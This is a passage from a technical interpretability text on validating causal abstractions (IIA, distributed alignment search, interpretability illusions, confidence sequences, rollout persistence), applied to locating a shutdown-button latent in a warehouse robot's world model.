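Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem in language models in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. Their models had to choose a pronoun for a person in a text, such as a technician already called "they". A model might retrieve the pronoun attached to the technician, repeat the most recent pronoun, or use the stereotype for the occupation. On mixed data, swaps testing each of the first two explanations reached an IIA of 1.00 in a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. Trinley and colleagues warn that mechanisms can score alike on such data just because they predict the same pronoun.

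They then built three sets of 14,400 examples, each designed to isolate one mechanism, and tested each learned subspace on all three. On the set that isolated recency, the recency subspace scored 0.99 and the retrieval subspace 0.26. On the other two sets, the recency subspace scored only 0.12 and 0.00. But the retrieval and stereotype subspaces tended to succeed and fail together across the models, so the data did not clearly separate those two mechanisms. A warehouse engineer should likewise expect some correlates to be harder than others to separate from the press, and should score every candidate latent on sources from all eight cells.

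Testing only inputs on which the network performs the task correctly is a common precaution, but it can remove the evidence the engineer needs. Li and colleagues use this filter so that ordinary mistakes do not count against an interpretation. For the noisy press-reading model, it raises the IIA of h₁ from 69 to 100 per cent, which is fair. But the operator-reading model without noise forecasts wrongly in every separating episode, so the filter would discard all of them and raise the IIA of h₂ from 95 to 100 per cent. The engineer should therefore report how many episodes the filter removes from each cell. If it removes every episode from the separating cells, the engineer already knows from the unedited forecasts that the model does not follow the press.

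Breaking down an intermediate IIA by cell is also useful, because the average can hide what a feature tracks. Li and colleagues trained a small network to compute "(p and q) or r" and found a feature that matched the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. The feature tracked r, so it worked mainly on inputs where "p and q" was false and the answer was r.

### Controls

Swapping random subspaces gives a baseline for swaps of the same size. On average, swapping a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional latent carries over k/d of the difference between two runs. With 1,000 dimensions, one random direction carries over about a thousandth, so a single direction that reliably flips the forecast is unusual. But if the forecast changes halfway between the pressed and unpressed latents along some direction, swapping a random 600-dimensional subspace would usually flip it too. A candidate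 subspace should therefore be small, and the engineer should compare it with a few hundred random ones of the same size at the same layer. This control doesn't help with the two-coordinate latent, where half of all directions flip the press-reading model's forecasts on ordinary pairs.

Swaps between runs with the same value of B should leave the power forecast unchanged. Suppose nobody presses the button in either run, but an operator is cleaning the panel in the source run. If copying the candidate latent makes the model predict a power cut, the latent either encodes the operator's presence or disturbs the model in some other way. Likewise, copying "not pressed" from a circuit-breaker episode into ordinary work should not make the model predict a power cut.

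The engineer should also check the rest of the prediction. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises IIA for using only the causal model's output and ignoring its variables, mechanisms and graph. In the press-reading model with the two-coordinate latent, swapping h₁ alone gives the same IIA as swapping the whole latent, and only the predicted operator distinguishes the two swaps. After the right swap, the operator in the decoded picture should be the same as in the base run. The edit should not immediately change the alarm either, although under the press graph the alarm may come on afterwards. The stricter score counts a swap as correct only if power, operator and alarm all match the graph.

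### Choosing the most informative swaps

Separating episodes take a lot of effort to stage, so the engineer will want to choose the ones that rule out the most hypotheses. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for this. Its researchers start with a list of candidate causal models, make an intervention on which the candidates disagree, and discard those that predicted the wrong result. They repeat this until no allowed intervention would separate the remaining models. If the true model was on the original list, every remaining model then agrees with it on every allowed intervention.

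Their test case resembles the warehouse. Each image showed three handwritten digits, one of which determined which of the other two the network had to classify as large or small. Large digits were always close to red and small ones close to green. Networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. After edits to a single digit, however, their answers disagreed with the shape-based labels 26 per cent of the time, because they had learned to rely on colour. In networks whose structure matched the candidates, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to determine how each network read the digits, about an eighth as many as random editing needed.

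The procedure failed when every candidate shared a false assumption. In some networks, a separate pathway performed the same function as a unit that all the candidates relied on, so changing that unit had no effect. Because the candidates agreed about what the unit did, nothing in the procedure called for testing it. With the widest range of edits, 97 per cent of runs on these networks ended in a false guarantee. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69 per cent of the false guarantees.

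The engineer should therefore reserve some swaps for random pairs, including pairs on which all the graphs agree. By Khanzadeh and colleagues' formula, the engineer needs ln(1/β)/ρ random swaps to have a probability of 1 − β of catching a failure that affects a share ρ of swaps. A 95 per cent chance of catching a failure that affects 5 per cent of swaps requires 60 random swaps.

### Error bars that survive peeking

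Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA as an estimate of an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions. The choice of population can change the result substantially. For one compressed version of an image classifier, estimated IIA was 98.4 per cent when each internal unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped and 55.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. In the warehouse, the definition of the population has to include the share of sources from each cell. With enough pairs drawn from the logs, the method would correctly certify an IIA above 90 per cent for the operator coordinate in the operator-reading model. Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation and does not establish whether an abstraction captures the right causal structure.

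If the engineer fixes the number of independent pairs in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error bar of

± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.05 and 400 pairs, the error bar is 6.8 percentage points, and an error bar of 5 points takes 738 pairs.

That guarantee fails if the engineer checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value with probability 1 − δ, so the engineer can stop at any time. Asiaee's simplest version replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²) after n pairs, and these values sum to δ over all n. The resulting intervals are wider, extending 14 points on either side after 400 pairs and taking about 4,200 pairs to narrow to 5 points.

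A betting method needs fewer swaps when scores vary little. To test whether IIA could be as low as 90 per cent, the engineer tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets at odds that would be fair if IIA were 90 per cent. The engineer rejects that value once the gambler has 1/δ, or 20 units. With the largest bet Asiaee allows, each correct swap multiplies the money by 1.05, so 62 correct swaps in a row are enough. In his experiments, an unaltered copy of the network reached this standard after 64 swaps, compared with 889 for the Hoeffding version.

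Engineers also tend to choose later pairs in response to earlier failures, which biases a simple average. Suppose the target population contains equal numbers of sources from all eight cells, and a candidate latent fails on every source in the cell where an operator cleans the panel and succeeds on all others. Its true IIA is 87.5 per cent. After noticing the failures, the engineer draws 70 per cent of sources from the original population and 30 per cent from the cleaning cell. That cell now supplies 38.75 per cent of sources, so the simple average falls to 61.25 per cent.

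Asiaee corrects this by weighting each score by the source's probability in the target population divided by its probability under the sampling rule actually used. Cleaning episodes get a weight of 0.125/0.3875, or about 0.32, and all others get 0.125/0.0875, or about 1.43. The weighted average is 0.6125 × 1.43, which restores the 87.5 per cent. The engineer may use all earlier results to choose the sampling rule, but must fix it before seeing the next score. Drawing a fixed share of sources from the target population limits the weights; if that share is 70 per cent, for example, no weight can exceed 1/0.7.

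Adaptive sampling did not reduce the number of swaps needed in Asiaee's comparison. Random sampling needed a median of 1,217 swaps to certify that a borderline IIA was above 90 per cent, while sampling guided by earlier failures needed 3,800. Showing that a poor abstraction's IIA was below 70 per cent took a median of 88 swaps with random sampling and 118 with guided sampling. It is simpler to put enough separating sources in the target population from the start, draw pairs at random, and report an interval for each cell.

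Reusing episodes can also make the error bars too narrow. Fifty episodes give 2,450 ordered pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each episode appears in 98 of them. To avoid this, the engineer can use each episode in only one pair, or estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole episodes.

Reporting the best result from many layers and directions also inflates the score. One remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates. With twenty candidates and 400 pairs, this widens the fixed-sample error bar from 6.8 to 9.1 points. The other is to choose the candidate on one set of episodes and measure its IIA on new ones.

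## Searching for the subspace without manufacturing it

To run an interchange intervention, the engineer must choose a subspace to swap. A probe's direction can be a poor choice because it reflects what is easy to decode, whether or not the forecast depends on it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead looks for a subspace whose swaps have the effect that the causal graph predicts. But DAS optimises the same score that the engineer wants to use as evidence, and it can reach a high score by triggering effects that never occur in the model's ordinary forecasts.

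### How distributed alignment search works

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced DAS to fix two weaknesses of earlier searches. Researchers had tested groups of neurons one at a time, which is slow because there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. They had also assumed that each variable has its own neurons, but networks often spread a variable over neurons that also encode other things.

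DAS keeps the network and the causal graph fixed and learns only an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the latent without stretching it. One training step for the warehouse model would go as follows.

1. Draw a base run b and a source run s, and work out the graph's forecast after copying B from s. Call it C(b, s).
2. Compute the rotated latents R h(b) and R h(s).
3. Replace the first k coordinates of R h(b) with those of R h(s), then rotate back:

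h′ = Rᵀ [P R h(s) + (I − P) R h(b)]

P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, I is the identity matrix, and Rᵀ reverses the rotation.

4. Let the model continue from h′ and record the probability p that it gives to C(b, s).
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the loss, summed over many pairs:

L(R) = −Σ log p(C(b, s) | b, h′)

After training, the engineer freezes R and measures IIA on new episodes. When k is 1, the swap is the same as the earlier swap along a single direction u.

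Geiger, Wu and colleagues set k by hand and tried several values. In a network with 16 units per layer, IIA rose from 0.88 to 1.00 as they enlarged the swapped part. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, which learns the size as well as the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to copy, and training gradually pushes these weights towards 0 or 1.

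For a yes-or-no variable such as the press, the engineer should start with one direction and add more only if IIA on new episodes clearly improves. Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional latent requires fitting k(d − k) numbers. With 1,000 dimensions, that is 999 numbers for one direction and 9,900 for ten. Fifty separating episodes are far too few to determine that many numbers, so the search will usually need a simulator.

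The held-out episodes should differ from the training episodes in more than their noise. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, tested DAS on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, and found that it could overfit when the training sentences contained only a few names. The warehouse engineer should therefore hold out camera positions as well as operators.

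In the first tests of DAS, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the pairs matched, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found subspaces for the two equalities with an IIA of up to 1.00, compared with 0.60 for the best groups of neurons in a brute-force search. Geiger, Wu and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the first pair's equality to test whether that subspace just stored the first object's identity. IIA was 0.51, about chance, so the subspace did not just store that identity.

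The same follow-up gave a different result for a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a subspace for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation inside that subspace could swap the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them. An engineer who finds a press subspace with several dimensions should search inside it for the operator in the same way.

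### What the search gains over a probe

The two-coordinate latent shows the advantage. Suppose there is no noise, and the press-reading model's probability of a power cut rises smoothly with h₁, passing 50 per cent at 0.5. The probe trained on the logs pointed 84 degrees away from h₁. Now run DAS on ordinary pairs only, in which B and O always agree. When the source is pressed and the base is not, a swap along a direction θ degrees from h₁ towards h₂ writes

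cos θ (cos θ + sin θ)

into h₁. The loss falls as this number rises, and the number peaks at 1.21 when θ is 22.5 degrees. DAS therefore returns a direction much closer to h₁ than the probe's, because swaps that miss h₁ don't change the forecast.

The direction is still wrong by 22.5 degrees. In ordinary pairs the operator always arrives with the press, so tilting the direction towards h₂ makes the swap larger and the forecast more confident. The tilt causes trouble when the press and the operator occur separately. For example, copying a plunger press into a run where an operator is cleaning the panel leaves h₁ at exactly 0.5, on the threshold. If the engineer trains on equal numbers of episodes from all eight cells, DAS returns h₁ itself.

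A better search still requires separating episodes. In the operator-reading model, DAS trained on ordinary pairs finds a direction 22.5 degrees from h₂. That direction works on ordinary pairs but, like h₂, always fails when the source is a separating episode and the base is an ordinary one.

### A direction that wakes a dormant pathway

The latent now has a third coordinate, h₃, which stays near zero in every real run. The model forecasts a power cut if h₁ exceeds 0.5 or h₃ exceeds 0.25. It ignores h₂, which encodes the operator. In the source run, an operator stands at the panel without pressing, and the latent is (0, 1, 0). In the base run, the room is empty, and the latent is (0, 0, 0).

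Swapping h₂ alone would not change the forecast because the model ignores it, and swapping h₃ alone would not change it because h₃ is the same in both runs. But if the engineer swaps along the diagonal of h₂ and h₃, u = (0, 1/√2, 1/√2), the edited latent is (0, 0.5, 0.5), since the runs differ by 1/√2 along u. The model now forecasts a power cut because h₃ is above 0.25, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the model uses the operator's presence.

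Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The misleading direction combines a disconnected part, which varies between runs but cannot affect the output, with a dormant part, which hardly varies but could affect the output if it did. The swap uses the variation in the disconnected part to move the dormant part.

Separating sources expose the illusion here because the source contains no press. They would not help if the disconnected part encoded the press itself, which a world model might store only to draw the button in its next predicted picture. The smallest example that Makelov and colleagues give has this form. A network copies its input x into three hidden units as (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Swapping along the diagonal of the first two units, from a run with input x′, gives

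((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

The output is then (x′ − x) + x = x′, exactly as if the swap had changed the third unit. IIA is perfect for both directions, even though this swap leaves the only unit that normally carries x to the output unchanged. The DAS loss is also the same for both, so minimizing it does not favor the correct direction.

Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model chooses which of two people to name next in a sentence. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the order of the names and heads in later layers read it. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between them but contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on this part and on the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference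 for the correct name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Feed-forward part of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward part, most of the direction's effect came from a disconnected component, one that cannot affect the output by itself, and swapping all the activations there slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after its disconnected component was removed. It was also close to the direction that most affects the later heads' attention, with a cosine of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

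The feed-forward direction changed which name the model chose in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift this size is still large for one of several components that contribute to an answer. In a larger GPT-2 model, they found directions that often changed where the model placed a landmark, for example from Paris to Rome. That effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part.

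### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, they argued that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a subspace, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. The three-unit network supports the second point, because Makelov and colleagues themselves show that rotating its hidden layer makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. If "causal" means only that a swap along a direction controls the output, the diagonal direction counts as causal.

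The diagonal can also be described as half of a pair of directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept this description, but their results suggest that such a pair would exist in every feed-forward layer between two parts that communicate, and they doubt that trained networks contain so many. Their best evidence is that they could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward weights with random numbers, where training cannot have put a useful variable.

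For a shutdown latent, controlling one output is not enough. After the diagonal swap in the three-unit network, the third unit still encodes the base's value, and the first is halfway between the base's value and the source's. Any other part of a world model that reads those units would get conflicting information about the button. An engineer who wants to set whether the button is pressed in the model's predictions should therefore treat such a direction as a failure, whichever definition of causality is right.

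To check for a manufactured subspace, the engineer removes the part of the direction that the next layer's weights map to zero and repeats the swap. Some latents have no such part because many later components read them. For one of these, the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues kept only the 192 of 768 dimensions that the three most relevant attention heads could read. The engineer should also swap the whole component, because a direction that works only when the rest of its component stays unchanged is suspect. It also helps to search where all the information must pass, such as the state that a recurrent world model carries to the next step, because no parallel path can then bypass the swap.

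### When the map does the network's work

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map. Sutter and colleagues prove that without a restriction on the map, the definition hardly rules anything out. For any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some map aligns them perfectly, at least for interventions that use values reached on actual inputs. The assumptions are:

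- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text or digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different latents, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some latent that would produce it.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable, and they prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random real-valued weights. The idea behind the proof is that a latent which differs for every input identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute any variable of the algorithm from the latent and place it in its own coordinate. When someone overwrites that coordinate, the map's inverse can return a latent that makes the network give the required answer.

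The result allows absurd explanations of the warehouse model. Define V as 1 when either someone is pressing the button or the number of pallets in view is even, but not both. An algorithm could compute V, combine it with the pallet count to recover B, and forecast the power correctly. If the network forecasts correctly and meets the result's other assumptions, some map will align V with its latent at an IIA of 100 per cent.

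Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned. They compared DAS's linear maps with nonlinear maps built from reversible neural networks. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, IIA under linear maps fell sharply in the third layer, as it had for Geiger, Wu and colleagues. Under the nonlinear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. Even when the network being analysed had random weights, the most complex map reached over 80 per cent IIA.

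They also used the name task with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size. A random network's latents still contain information about the sentence. A powerful map can use that information to compute the answer and then write a latent that makes the network output it, in which case IIA measures what the map has learned.

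On the equality task, none of the maps could align the network with an algorithm that stored the first object's identity, although the latents seem to contain that identity. On the name task, a nonlinear map had a low IIA when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data.

### The case for linear maps

A rotation changes the latent's coordinates, so it can isolate V only if the network has already computed V from the press and the pallet count. Linear maps also match how networks use their activations, since each layer begins by taking weighted sums of them. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer nonlinear map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, while the linear map's IIA rose as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards linear representations, but that they cannot formally justify the preference.

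Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't remove the risk of manufacturing an effect. Linear maps sometimes reached an IIA above the Pythia model's own accuracy, and the illusion in GPT-2 used a single linear direction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks. It could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input.

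Linear maps can also miss real variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence by giving each position a different order of magnitude, so no rotation can separate the positions. They knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, but this is limited reassurance about world models because many of them are recurrent.

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the theorem by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some suitable map, even a contrived one, aligns the two, because the map lets someone control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they hold that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do on untested inputs or after further training, which a contrived map is unlikely to do. They think restricting the maps to linear ones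 is justified only so far as it helps to find variables that generalise, and that the right restriction may differ between kinds of system.

This is a useful standard for the shutdown latent because an agent will plan in situations outside the test set. The engineer can train the map on episodes of operators pressing the button, cleaning the panel or staying away, then test it on plunger presses. A map that picks out the model's own press variable should still work if the model forecasts plunger presses correctly, whereas one that detects an operator's arm on the button will probably fail.

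Geiger, Harding and Icard also require that a representation be capable of error, which suggests another check. The world model will sometimes miss a press and forecast that the motors will keep running. If the forecast depends on the candidate latent, the latent should indicate "not pressed" in those episodes. If it indicates "pressed", the map is probably extracting the press from information that the forecast does not use.

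An untrained network gives a baseline for how much IIA the search can manufacture. The engineer runs the same search, with the same k and number of training steps, on a copy of the world model with random weights. A second copy should have random weights only in the component under test. This baseline is harder to beat because the trained layers after that component can still turn an artificial edit into a forecast of a power cut. If IIA in the fully trained model is not clearly higher than in both copies, the search provides no evidence of a learned press variable.

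Random labels provide another baseline. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal abstraction in 2024. In the warehouse, the engineer would give each source episode a random label, train the map to make the power forecast match that label, and measure IIA on the training pairs.

### How far an edited latent strays

Both the illusion and the powerful maps can work by writing latents that no real run would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that even simple coordinate swaps can produce such latents. Suppose the natural latents for some class fill a disc of radius r. A swap that combines the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its top point gives a new point r√2 from the centre, outside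 the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that repeated swaps eventually produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

Grant and colleagues then measured the effect in practice for three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding latents with a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks a latent into many rarely active features), and Boundless DAS. In each case, the edited latents were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural latents were from each other. They stress that this alone does not invalidate a method.

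A departure is harmless to a claim about the output if the rest of the network ignores it. If the next layer multiplies the latent by W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v has no effect on later layers. The same holds if a layer responds only to a coordinate's sign and the edit makes the coordinate larger without changing its sign. A departure is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway that gives the expected answer for the wrong reason, or if it causes a change that appears only in situations the experimenter did not test. In the warehouse, for example, an edit might correctly make the model predict that the power is off, but also make it predict a fall in reward whenever a pallet is nearby.

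The three-unit network shows why the engineer should not rely on plain distance. Its natural latents are (0, 0, 0) when x = 0 and (1, 0, 1) when x = 1. In this example, the base has x = 0 and the source has x = 1.

| Swap | Edited latent | Distance to nearest natural latent | Distance counting only the units that affect the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit, which carries x | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0 |
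| Diagonal of first and second units | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Ignoring the first unit, which cannot affect the output, the correct swap gives values that occur in real runs, while the misleading swap gives the second unit a value it never has. Yet the misleading swap looks more natural by plain distance. The engineer should therefore measure distance only in the dimensions that later layers use, and scale each by its natural spread. In the warehouse example, if h₃ has a natural standard deviation of 0.02, a value of 0.5 is 25 standard deviations from its mean.

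To address this, Grant and colleagues add a term to the search's loss that penalises edited latents for leaving the natural distribution. They adapted this term, the counterfactual latent loss, from earlier work by Grant. When used with Boundless DAS on a seven-billion-parameter language model, it brought the edited latents closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. A version that applies only to the dimensions with causal effects improved swaps on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. They present the loss as a first step towards a solution.

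For the warehouse model, the penalty could measure the distance between an edited latent and latents from the factorial episodes with the same values of B, O and A. Because the penalty is part of the training objective, a small distance on the training episodes is no longer independent evidence, so the engineer has to measure the distance again on new episodes.

### Rival maps and rival graphs

A high IIA also doesn't rule out that another explanation would fit equally well. Researchers usually choose an algorithm first and then search the network for its variables, a procedure that Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) call "what-then-where" in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Their paper shows that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it.

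Some of this ambiguity, like the one between the press graph and the alarm graph, doesn't matter to an agent designer who only needs to set B. It is a bigger problem if two subspaces both pass, because editing one may leave the other encoding the old value. The engineer should repeat the search from several random starting points. If the subspaces it finds have similar IIAs but point in different directions, either the data are not enough to identify a unique press latent or the model stores more than one copy.

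The most important rivals are the operator (O) and the alarm (A). The engineer should fit a map for each, with the same k and training budget, training it to make the power forecast follow O or A in the source instead of B. On ordinary pairs, the press map and the operator map have identical targets, so the search returns the same direction for both.

Even with equal numbers of episodes from every cell, the wrong map can beat chance. In the noiseless press-reading model, swapping along a direction 30 degrees from h₁ towards h₂ makes the power forecast follow the source's operator 62.5 per cent of the time, although the model ignores the operator. The swap uses variation in h₂ to move h₁, much as the swap in the illusion used it to move h₃. The press map scores 100 per cent on the same pairs, so the engineer should compare the maps' scores with each other rather than with 50 per cent.

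The engineer should also freeze each map before comparing the maps on new kinds of episode, because retraining lets them adapt to each dataset and can make every explanation look good. In their pronoun study, Trinley and colleagues compared three explanations. When they retrained the maps on each diagnostic dataset, all nine IIAs for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model were between 0.82 and 1.00. With one frozen map per explanation, the scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.94.

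If no map clearly performs best, the pattern of failures may show what the latent tracks. Li and colleagues group inputs so that at least 98 per cent of the pairs within each group can be swapped successfully in both directions. They then train a classifier to predict an input's group from its known properties. By repeating this procedure on their small logic task, they recovered all the intermediate variables from a first guess that contained only the output. For the warehouse, the known properties would be B, O, A and details such as the robot's load. If swaps of the supposed press latent succeed when both episodes have an operator or neither does, but fail when only one does, the latent probably mixes the press with the operator's presence.

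## Checking that the edit lasts through the model's own predictions

The tests so far score the model's prediction for the next step. A planner looks further ahead with a rollout, a sequence of predictions in which the world model feeds its own outputs or states back to itself. If an edit cuts the predicted power at one step but the motors start again four steps later, the agent will plan to deliver pallets when it should be planning for a shutdown. The engineer therefore also needs to test whether the edit persists, by writing "pressed" into the candidate latent once, letting the model run freely, and checking whether it keeps predicting a robot without power.

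### Why one correct prediction is not enough

The button press is brief, but the power stays off afterwards. Once the operator has walked away, a robot without power looks just like a parked one, so the predicted picture alone isn't enough to keep the motors off in later predictions, and the model's state has to retain the information that the button was pressed.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, score an edit separately at the moment of editing and afterwards. Let q(h) be the accuracy of the prediction h steps after the edit, on a scale from 0 to 100. Then

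immediate gain = q_edited(0) − q_unedited(0)
sustained gain = (1/H) Σ [q_edited(h) − q_unedited(h)], summed over h = 1 to H

Suppose the warehouse model forecasts a power cut whenever some value exceeds 0.5, and the engineer sets that value to 1 at step 0. Without the edit, the model forecasts that the power stays on, so it is wrong at every step about what pressing the button would do. The result of the edit depends on where in the model the engineer makes it.

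| Where the engineer writes "pressed" | Steps at which the model forecasts no power | Immediate gain | Sustained gain over eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| an activation that feeds only the current forecast | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| a memory that keeps 80% of its value at each step | 0 to 3 | 100 | 37.5 |
| a memory that keeps its whole value | 0 to 8 | 100 | 100 |

In the middle row, the stored value falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and then 0.41, which is below the threshold. A one-step test gives all three edits the maximum score.

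Prediction errors also build up during a rollout. If each step adds an error of size ε to the latent and nothing corrects it, the error after h steps is about hε. A planner that sums predicted rewards over H steps also sums these errors, and ε + 2ε + … + Hε is about εH²/2. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound of this kind, in which small latent errors can bias the predicted return in proportion to the square of the planning horizon.

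A rare event such as a press may be especially likely to fade from the model's predictions. *Biased Dreams* (2026) studies recurrent state-space models, the family that includes Dreamer, and reports that their rollouts can drift towards parts of the latent space that the training data cover well, even where the real environment would behave differently. If those parts also carry high reward, the predicted return can be too high. In the warehouse logs, ordinary work is common and rewarded, so a rollout that begins with a press could drift back to predicting that the robot moves pallets.

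A lasting effect doesn't show that the edit encoded a press, because the model's state can also retain the fact that an operator came to the panel. The copied value must still come from an episode in which one happened without the other.

### The test for the warehouse robot

The engineer compares four runs with the same history and the same wheel commands.

| Run | What happens after the chosen step | What it supplies |
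|---|---|---|
| Unedited | the model predicts freely from the base latent | the forecast without a press |
| Edited | the engineer writes "pressed" once and the model predicts freely | the result under test |
| Observed press | the model receives the frame in which the plunger hits the button, then predicts freely | a check that the model can forecast a shutdown at all |
| Real press | the simulator or the warehouse carries on | the right answer |

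The base is an unpressed episode from the factorial set. Its matched twin, in which the plunger hits the button, supplies the last two runs. The value to write should come from a different pressed episode. If it came from the twin, a swap that copied the whole scene would score as well as one that copied only the press.

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) used DAS to edit a network's hidden state at a single step, then let the network run and counted the trials in which it continued correctly. LSTMs carry two state vectors from step to step, so the paper applied DAS to both together. An engineer whose world model has several memories should do the same.

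Many world models draw random numbers at every step, so two rollouts can diverge even without an edit. *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) proposes giving both rollouts the same history and random numbers, so that any difference comes from the intervention. It also defines a measure that penalises changes in parts of the scene that the intervention could not have affected. Ma, Shi and Xu have not yet reported experiments with this framework, but Yao and colleagues used shared random numbers in theirs.

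At every later step, the engineer compares the predicted power, motion and reward with what happens after the real press. Partway through, the engineer should also change the wheel commands. The new commands should make the robot turn or speed up in the unedited run but have no effect in the edited run. This tests whether the model predicts a robot without power or only one that stands still for a while.

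### Corrections that fade

*RolloutFaith* and the other studies discussed here show how long edits can last and which parts of a model carry them, though none tested a shutdown event. Yao and colleagues tested DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, which predicts discrete latents with a transformer, on three tasks. They scored the predicted map tiles in Crafter, a survival game on a grid; the outline of the cart and pole in Cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole; and the terrain in CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels.

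In each trial, the model made four predictions without real observations, received one edit during the next prediction, and then ran on its own predictions for eight more steps. The strongest edit, reference activation patching, replaced the activation at a chosen place with the one computed from the real observation. Because this resembles swapping the whole latent, it can show that a correction at that place lasts, but not which variable the correction changed.

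Yao and colleagues also fitted ten editors that estimated the correction without access to the real activation. These included probe directions, average differences, an adaptation of DAS, and LoReFT, which learns a small subspace and what to write into it. The table gives gains in percentage points, which are comparable only within a task because each task has its own measure of accuracy.

| Model and task | Patching, immediate | Patching, sustained over eight steps | Best fitted editor, sustained |
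|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

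Patching gave a lasting gain in all nine combinations and beat the best fitted editor in eight. When Yao and colleagues lengthened the scoring window from one later step to eight, the average gain from patching fell in five combinations and rose in others, most clearly for DIAMOND on Cartpole.

One CoinRun trial with STORM shows why the unedited run is necessary. Patching raised terrain accuracy from 72.2 to 96.4 per cent at the edit. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0 per cent in the edited run and 61.3 per cent in the unedited run, so an advantage of nearly 9 points remained. An engineer who looked only at the edited run might conclude that the correction had disappeared, because accuracy had fallen below its level before the edit. Yao and colleagues chose this trial because it showed a visible repair followed by a decline. The average gain for STORM on CoinRun fell from 6.17 points at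 the edit to 2.65 eight steps later.

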